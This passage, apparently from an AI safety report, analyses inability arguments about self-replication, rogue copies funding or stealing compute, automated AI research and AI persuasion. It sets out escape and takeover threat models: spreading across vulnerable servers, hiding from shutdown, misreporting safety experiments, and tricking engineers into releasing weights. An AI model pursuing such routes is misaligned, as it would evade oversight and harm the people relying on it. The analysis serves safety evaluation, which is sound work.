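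The copies could also make further copies. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, using a different weakness each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

The servers were easy targets, however. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and stored its login details where real web applications rarely do. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack and made sure the server had suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. Air and colleagues think that finding such reachable, vulnerable servers on the internet is probably the main obstacle to real-world replication.

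By a rough calculation, if every copy of a model tried once an hour to copy itself onto another server and a third of the attempts worked, the population would grow by a third each hour and pass ten billion in less than four days. The copies would run out of vulnerable servers long before then. The number of vulnerable servers therefore limits growth much more than the success rate does. A developer who measures only the success rate learns little about how far a model could spread.

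Counting only vulnerable GPU servers may underestimate that supply. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in a simplified test, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match that level by the end of 2026 if such models kept improving at their usual rate.

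Such a population would be hard to switch off because no single company would host it. It would double over days rather than hours, which would give defenders some time to respond. With a doubling time of three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. The copies would be small models on slow hardware, so their survival alone would not make them capable of a catastrophe.

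### Earning money

A model that can't steal hardware has to pay for it. There is less evidence on whether models can earn money than on whether they can copy themselves, and most of it shows them doing poorly. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. In four runs it made nothing. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

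These results seem to conflict with RepliBench, where acquiring money was one of the models' better areas. Different tasks probably explain the difference. A benchmark can test whether a model passes a financial company's checks, but a business also has to attract customers. That takes judgement over days or weeks with little clear feedback, and METR found agents much weaker at this kind of work.

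Four runs of four days are a small sample, and a slow start is normal for a business. More importantly, an escaped copy would need only enough income to pay for its own computing, not a good business.

### Stealing it

Theft suits the models' skills much better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt to break into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A model first beat AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

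*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

The result probably overstates what these models could do against a real company, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. After breaking in, a model would also have to turn its access into money or computing power and keep it after the victim noticed. But a developer could no longer argue that these models lack the skill to get into well-protected computers. It would have to argue that they would fail at the later steps, about which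 there is much less public evidence.

### The break-even calculation

A copy that rents its hardware can sustain itself if it earns more per hour than the hardware costs. Air and colleagues give cloud prices of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B, and $5 to $8 for the two more powerful H100s that Qwen3.5-122B needs. At the middle of each range, a copy of the smaller model has to earn $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, and a copy of the larger one $6.50 an hour, or $156 a day. That looks easy, given what human programmers charge.

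It is harder if the copy can't find paid work every hour, or if companies keep closing its accounts. Suppose a copy rents hardware for *H* hours at a price of *c* an hour, has paid work for *h* of those hours, and loses an amount *F* when a company freezes its money. To break even, it has to earn:

income per paid hour = (c × H + F) / h

In the table's scenario, a payment company closes the copy's account after every ten days of trading and freezes $100. The copy then takes two days to open a new account, and during that time it earns nothing but still pays rent.

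| Situation | One A100 | Two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work every hour, no closures | $1.50 | $6.50 |
| Paid work half the time, no closures | $3.00 | $13.00 |
| Paid work every hour, with closures | $2.22 | $8.22 |
| Paid work half the time, with closures | $4.43 | $16.43 |

In the worst case here, the smaller model needs about three times the simple break-even income. That is still not much money, so closures and idle time alone would not stop a copy that was good at valuable work.

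Competition may be a bigger obstacle. Anyone can legally rent an A100, run the same open-weight model and offer the same service. As more people do so, the price will tend to fall towards the cost of computing. Legal sellers rarely lose their accounts, so they profit at any price between $1.50 and $2.22, a range in which the rogue copy loses money. The copy could avoid this competition by being better than anything the public can rent, as a stolen frontier model might be, or by earning money illegally.

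The number of copies grows only if each copy, on average, saves enough to start more than one new copy before it is shut down. Suppose that starting a copy costs $100 and that somebody permanently shuts down each copy after ten days on average. If a copy earns $2.00 an hour and costs $1.50 an hour to run, it saves $120, enough to start 1.2 new copies, so the population grows. If competition cuts its income by 10%, to $1.80 an hour, it saves $72, enough for 0.72 of a copy. The population then shrinks, even though each copy still earns more than it costs to run.

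We can do the same sum for stolen hardware. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that used a stolen A100 for ten days would save $360 in rent. If each attempted theft cost $168, as the median Zero Energy run did, stealing would be cheaper than renting as long as at least 47% of attempts succeeded. For a server with eight of these GPUs, the required success rate falls to about 6%. These estimates are rough because a real attack may not cost the same as a simulated one, and a company may notice a heavily used GPU sooner than other intrusions. They suggest that hacking could pay even with a low success rate if the model can find large servers.

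A copy can also survive for a while with no income. The $5,000 that Opus 4.7 failed to increase would have rented one A100 for about 139 days, or two H100s for about 32 days. Failing to earn money therefore limits how long a model can last and how far it can spread, but doesn't stop it from acting in the meantime.

### How large a rogue population could become

There are good reasons to expect a population of rogue copies to stay small. If the copies pay for their hardware, they depend on cloud and payment companies that can identify customers and close accounts. The cheapest models to run are also the least capable, while a frontier model would need expensive hardware that relatively few companies own. Anybody who found one copy could study it and warn the others' hosts. And if the developer still had the original model, it could run many more copies than the escaped model could afford and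 use them to search for it.

Air and colleagues are less optimistic about shutting copies down. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so copies could spread much faster than companies usually detect intrusions. The copies also used several methods to transfer the weights and set themselves up in different ways, which makes them harder to find by searching for a single pattern. Moving large models between servers is normal in AI work, so the transfers might not stand out.

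The disagreement depends largely on where the copies run. Rented hardware makes the defenders' job easier, because the provider has to bill a customer, whom they can try to identify. Hacked hardware has no such customer, but the copies have to keep finding new machines as owners repair the old ones. None of the tests described here measured how long a population of copies could last while people were trying to remove it.

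Even a small population of copies would weaken the developer's other inability arguments. A developer usually tests a model for hours or days on a fixed budget. Kinniment and colleagues point out that once a model can replicate, people have to consider what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could fine-tune themselves, build better software, or commit fairly simple crimes, such as blackmail, on a large scale. The original test results would then be weak evidence about the limits of what the population could do.

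Personal agents make some of these barriers less important. People connect them to their own email, browsers and payment accounts so that the agents can run errands and buy things. Such an agent already has money to spend and an owner who has passed the identity checks. It also runs on a company's servers, so it doesn't have to find hardware. If it could spend $500 without its owner objecting, it could rent an A100 for about two weeks. A developer that relied on its model being unable to open a bank account would have to withdraw that part of its argument, even if the model had not improved.

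The agent may not need to copy any weights either. Often it consists of instructions, a record of its earlier work and software that sends requests to a model elsewhere. These files are tiny compared with a model's weights. If one company cut off the agent's access, the agent could send its requests to another company or to an open-weight model on a rented machine. However, an agent that switched models would keep only the aims written in its files, so it would lose any misalignment that was in the original model's weights.

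Personal agents still face the last barrier, which is survival. The owner can cancel the card, and the company running the model can close the account and look for other agents behaving the same way. The owner or the company would probably notice if an agent began to spend heavily. The risk is greater if many agents each spend a little, because each owner would see only a small unexplained charge.

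Anthropic and OpenAI put less weight on replication in their policies than they used to. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and stopped using it as a threshold for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks before a release to a research category. A developer arguing that its model could not survive on its own may therefore have to run tests that its policy no longer requires, including some in which people try to shut the copies down.

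## Automating AI research

Escaped copies of a model would be about as capable as the original unless they could build something better. The same limit applies to a misaligned model that has not escaped. It may be bad at planning or at hiding its aims, but if it could do AI research, it might train a successor without those weaknesses. A model that can do AI research could therefore overcome most of the other inabilities that its developer relies on.

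The inability argument is that a model that can't do AI research on its own can't start a runaway process in which misaligned systems build stronger ones. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that the value at stake in automated AI research could be a multiple of that in the other dangers it assesses. In the worst case, models with dangerous goals would do most of the research, and humanity could lose control of civilisation. Anthropic thought harm on this scale was at least plausible once AI could do nearly everything people do to advance research.

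### The feedback model

A simple model from the economics of growth describes when such a process would run away. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

yearly percentage growth in A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra labour. It is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

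*L* grows only as fast as a company can hire when people supply the labour, but when AI supplies it, better software also means more or better researchers on the same hardware. If *L* rises in proportion to *A*, growth is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows the size of this effect if the first tenfold improvement takes a year.

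| | First tenfold gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.3 | 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 3 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 | 12 months | 19 months | 30 months | 48 months |

If the trend in the first row continued indefinitely, software would become infinitely good in less than three years. That is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the process. The model can't predict where that limit is, only whether progress speeds up or slows down before reaching it.

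Estimates of the two exponents are rough. Cotra (2026) assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, which makes λ about 0.5. A runaway process would then require β below 0.5, which means each doubling of *A* must slow further progress by less than about 30%.

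One way to estimate β is from past growth rates. If software and labour both grew at steady rates, the added labour must have offset the growing difficulty of improving the software, and λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. For instance, if software became three times as efficient each year while labour doubled, the ratio would be about 1.6 (ln 3 / ln 2), which is high enough that AI labour could start a runaway process. But companies also gave their researchers more computing power every year, and some of the progress came from that. The calculation therefore overstates how productive labour was, and the true ratio could be below one.

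### The limit from partial automation

AI doesn't supply all the labour yet, and the work it can't do limits the gain. If AI takes over a share *f* of a fixed workload and does it *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, that part takes 8% of the original total time. The remaining 20% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 28% of the original time and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would go only five times faster. For research to keep accelerating, the share that needs people has to keep shrinking.

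Figures about code can mislead because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In the essay behind that report, Anthropic wrote that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If writing code once took 40% of an engineer's time and now goes eight times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.5 times faster.

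The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they will do more of whatever has become easier, such as running a hundred experiments where they used to run ten. The formula may therefore underestimate the gain, though the extra experiments are probably less valuable than the ones people would have chosen first.

### Anthropic's February 2026 case

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". Its main premise was that Claude Opus 4.6 was not able, or nearly able, to fully automate research in important fields. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understands AI research best.

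Benchmarks could no longer support this premise for Opus 4.6, which scored near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. For another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better tools and software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought this more likely than not. They said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity, with answers ranging from a 30% to a 700% gain.

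METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it. The lowest answer staff could give was "less than 50%", so the result would have been the same whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%, an enormous difference for a catastrophic risk.

METR also thought that the survey's design favoured low answers. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model needed a stricter safety level, and put the most important question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers were reassuring. METR had no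 reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but found that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no even though that person had never directly answered the question.

METR agreed, based on evidence from outside the report, that the risk was very low. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

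METR's most important objection was that AI can greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, and a better survey would not have answered this. METR gave the example of AI systems that write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Such systems couldn't replace a researcher, but they could still make progress several times faster. Anthropic had therefore shown at most that one kind of dangerous acceleration was unlikely.

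The premise about full automation was also getting harder to test. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success to focus on.

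### The revised threshold and the August report

Anthropic changed its threshold in July. According to Cotra, a researcher at METR, the new policy has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

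The new threshold partly answers METR's objection, since it covers research that people still direct. But it also changes Anthropic's claim from one about the model's skill to one about the company's pace of progress. A developer can at least try to find out whether a model can replace a researcher before using the model widely. The pace of progress also depends on how many copies the company runs and how well its staff use them, so a company below the threshold may have a model that could take it well above the threshold once people learn to use it.

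Changes in the rate of progress also take time to detect. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that its rate of improvement had been fairly steady for about a year. METR later dated the start of the acceleration to October 2025. Developers can measure a trend only after several models have followed it, so they may learn late that they have crossed a threshold based on that trend.

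Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production systems. thezvi also noticed a large jump on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, with scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, observes that the company did so with noticeably less conviction.

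The private version was less definite about the factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic still added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

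In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But a developer whose own central estimate is just below the threshold of two can't use "we have not reached the threshold" as a premise.

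In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again rated the risk from automated research as low. It gave two reasons: the model remained well below the company's human researchers, and its ability to accelerate research was in line with current trends. The second reason is weak if the trend is itself an acceleration. METR (2026) handled this better when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. It asked separately whether using the new model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

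### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR then studied the acceleration from inside Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, spent eleven weeks there between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

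METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

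The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

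Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

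Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The second condition may explain some of the disagreement. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress only about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Whether that counts depends on whether AI must account for all of the doubling or only most of it.

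A doubling also suggests that AI already does much of the research labour. Cotra points out that overall progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so doubling it through software alone would require software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of AI's contribution is uncertain. With λ at 0.5, that requires 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so she guesses that about 10 times as much labour is needed today. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

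Under the formula for partial automation, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90% of the original work, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of AI as a helpful assistant. But the labour required depends heavily on λ. If λ were 0.7, a 2.5-fold improvement in software progress would take only about 3.7 times the labour, compared with 6.3 times when λ is 0.5.

The assessment doesn't show that a runaway process has begun. The rate of progress could double and then hold steady, or fall again as ideas get harder to find. To tell whether the process is a runaway one, we would need to know whether progress will keep getting faster without faster growth in computing power, which depends on whether λ exceeds β. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic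 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so even well-informed outsiders can underestimate an acceleration that is already under way.

The newest models still seem unable to fully automate AI research. METR (2026) examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could automate AI research fully. So Anthropic's premise from February may still be true, even though its research has probably accelerated about as much as its new threshold allows. METR had warned about this combination in its first review.

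### What a model can do without running research

The inability argument is most convincing for a model with no human help. An escaped model would need both research skill and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a rogue group with as much research labour as its developer but one ten-thousandth of the computing power would improve its software only a hundredth as fast. A rogue deployment inside an AI company might get more computing power, but it would have to hide the experiments. So a lack of research skill or computing power could prevent a runaway process outside human control.

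The argument is much weaker when the model works for people who are already doing the research. Suppose a safety team asks an agent to run 200 experiments, and the agent misreports the one that would have revealed a problem. The team has already chosen the question, designed the project and provided the computers. The agent only has to recognise which result matters and change it without anyone noticing. It does not have to manage an ambiguous week-long task or know how to set priorities, the two main gaps Anthropic's staff identified in Opus 4.6. Several of the sabotage pathways Anthropic describes work this way, and a threshold for research automation does not measure them.

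Faster research makes this kind of sabotage easier. If AI helps a team produce ten times as many results but the team has the same number of hours to check them, each result gets a tenth of the attention. The team could use other AI systems as reviewers, but reviewers trained by the same company may have the same flaws.

Damage to research can also be accidental. thezvi objects that Anthropic's list of pathways concentrates on deliberate harm, and points to failures at OpenAI that led up to an AI-driven hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By thezvi's account, those failures included an accidental corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline. That accident did not require a model that could run a research programme.

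Misalignment could also pass from one model to the next when AI speeds up research that people still direct. A company may use its current model to write training data, build tests and grade the next model's answers, so a flaw in the current model can affect the next one. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a warning from Anthropic that today's rare misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors".

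Whether a flaw compounds depends on how much of it survives each generation of models. Suppose a model behaves badly in one of every 10,000 tasks, and without intervention that rate would triple with each generation. After five generations, it would be about 2.4%. If the developer removes two-thirds of the problem each time, the rate stays at one in 10,000. Faster research fits more generations into a year and leaves less time to find the flaw in each one, though it doesn't by itself change how much the rate grows per generation.

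A company could use the same AI to speed up safety research. If safety research sped up as much as other AI research, each new model would get as much of it as before, in less calendar time. But the evidence of acceleration comes mostly from well-specified tasks, and it is often hard to specify what a safe model would do or to check whether a model is hiding something. So AI will probably speed up safety research less than it speeds up training better models. Each new model could then have less safety research behind it than the last, even if no model could do research alone.

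## Persuading and manipulating people

A model that can't rent a server, pass an identity check or run a laboratory might still get a person to do these things for it. This objection could undermine most inability arguments, because a developer who shows that a model lacks a technical or physical ability may have shown only that it would need help.

A model could get people's help by convincing them that its aims are good or by deceiving them about what they are doing. It could also ask someone who already thinks of it as a friend, or pay people, who would not need to believe anything or even know that their employer is an AI. Persuasion seemed essential to only one of Anthropic's eight pathways, the distortion of government decisions, but that understates its importance if people can supply abilities that the other pathways require.

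Even unreliable human help can make a large difference. Suppose a plan requires installing hardware, a step that the model has a 1% chance of completing alone and that a competent person would complete 90% of the time. If the model has a 20% chance of finding someone who will help and keep quiet, its chance of getting through that step rises to about 18% (0.2 × 0.9). The developer can then no longer rely on that step to limit the whole plan's chance of success to 1%.

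People can readily supply a model with physical labour, identity papers and permissions. Planning is harder to get from them, because the model still has to decide what to ask for and keep its helpers organised. The AI that ran Andon Labs' shop had human staff and still made scheduling mistakes. A skilled and committed helper could take over the planning too, but the model would first have to recruit that person.

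### Four kinds of influence

Researchers often use "persuasion" for several abilities that would help a misaligned model in very different ways.

| Kind of influence | Example | Pathways it could open | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions | Many voters turn against a law on AI | Distorted government decisions, slowly and indirectly | Conversations with a very large number of people |
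| Tricking someone into one action | An engineer approves a request for access to model weights | Escape, rogue deployment, back doors | A few minutes with one person who doesn't check |
| Recruiting a lasting helper | Someone hosts a copy of the model and opens accounts for it | Escape and independent operation, and harm that needs physical work | Months of loyalty or pay, and silence |
| Influencing a powerful decision-maker | An official or executive acts on the model's advice | Distorted government decisions, and sabotage of safety research | Access to the person, and their trust |

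Most of the evidence is about changing opinions, which is probably the least useful of the four to a misaligned model. Persuading one engineer to approve a request might get the model a server, but shifting 10,000 people's answers to a question about housing policy by ten points would not.

### Experiments on opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model,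 prompt and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

A model did not have to be large to be persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A model could therefore be good at changing minds while being far too weak to hack a company or plan a long project, and the same might be true of a rogue copy running on cheap hardware.

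Giving the models personal information about the person added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had found a larger benefit in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater, but without those details it had no clear advantage. The study was small, and the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 26% to 161%. The British experiments were much larger, so they are better evidence of how much personal information adds.

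Neither study shows how models compare with professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares them in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

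Relative to a neutral conversation, randomly chosen people moved opinions by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI models moved them by 13.9 in the first two experiments. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, these debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

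The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write and how fast. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their performance matched the debaters'. This suggests that the models are not unusually good at understanding people, and that they would lose some of their advantage in a slow exchange of short messages with a colleague. But a developer can't base an inability argument on this, because a model that only matches a coached debating champion is still very persuasive.

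### From opinions to actions

A misaligned model would usually need to get people to act, and how well it changes their opinions is a poor guide to whether it can do that. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, packing a conversation with facts was the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign.

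The models also got most of their extra signatures from people who already supported the cause. A model trying to recruit a helper could likewise look for someone who already wanted what it was offering, or who already believed that AI systems deserve more freedom. An experiment on randomly chosen participants would therefore underestimate its chances of success.

In one test in the study with expert persuaders, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

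Google DeepMind researchers studied manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They define it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting the facts. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with tasks about public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions, and a third group read one-sided information cards.

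Results varied by subject. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not to donate. On investments, both versions made people more willing to stake their bonus. On health, the model changed some beliefs but had no significant effect on what people did. These effects look weaker than those in the donation experiment, partly because one-sided cards are a harder comparison than casual chat. A developer who tested only the health task could reach a reassuring conclusion that would be wrong for the other two subjects.

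The model also did not need manipulative tactics to succeed. In the policy conversations, they appeared in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it did not, but it was about equally effective in both cases. A monitor that looks for guilt, fear and false urgency could therefore miss a model that influences people with ordinary arguments.

### What the experiments leave out

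The sacrifices in these experiments were tiny: a signature, a few minutes, or a bonus of a pound or a few dollars. Nobody had to break the law, hide anything from an employer, or keep helping for months. The participants were also paid to sit through the conversation. A 20-point rise in petition signing therefore doesn't show whether a model could get someone to steal a set of weights.

Better experiments would be hard to run because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause real harm to their participants. That rules out experiments that recruit people into crimes. A developer who claims that a model could not find a lasting helper therefore has almost no direct evidence for it, and in a safety case this lack of evidence counts against the developer.

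There is also little evidence about powerful decision-makers. In the opinion experiments, each participant heard one persuader, whereas an official or executive usually has advisers, opponents and time to think. Google DeepMind's decision sabotage test, in which models often swayed people undetected, comes closer to those conditions. In the research on expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. An executive reading a model's long summary of safety results may be no better at spotting a false one.

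### How developers treat the ability

Google DeepMind and OpenAI took opposite approaches to manipulation in 2025. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety policy. Under the current wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would likely add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind labels the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such a model's weights, because harm from manipulation tends to develop slowly and society can defend itself.

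OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, removed persuasion from the list. The company now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

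The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the last criterion was the only one that could explain the removal, and objected that people might be unable to stop or undo persuasion once it had started. OpenAI's reasoning seems sound for public opinion, which usually shifts slowly enough for others to respond, but it is much weaker for a single action. If a model talks an engineer into releasing its weights, changing the engineer's mind the next day won't get them back. OpenAI does still address part of this danger, since it lists long-range autonomy as a research area and its definition includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

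OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back into its policies in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI prefers to watch for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand. That may be a reasonable way to catch an influence campaign, but it can't support a claim made before release that a model is unable to manipulate people.

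Both companies' policies mainly address people who use a model to manipulate others. Google DeepMind classifies its threshold under misuse and requires safeguards against such misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders. That rule would not cover a model that talked the company's own engineers into something. The company's separate level for stealth and situational awareness does cover internal use, but its definition doesn't mention persuasion. A developer making an inability argument about misalignment would therefore need tests that neither policy clearly requires.

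### Fading, reporting and detection

Defenders of the inability argument can reply that the effects wear off. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An earlier follow-up found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

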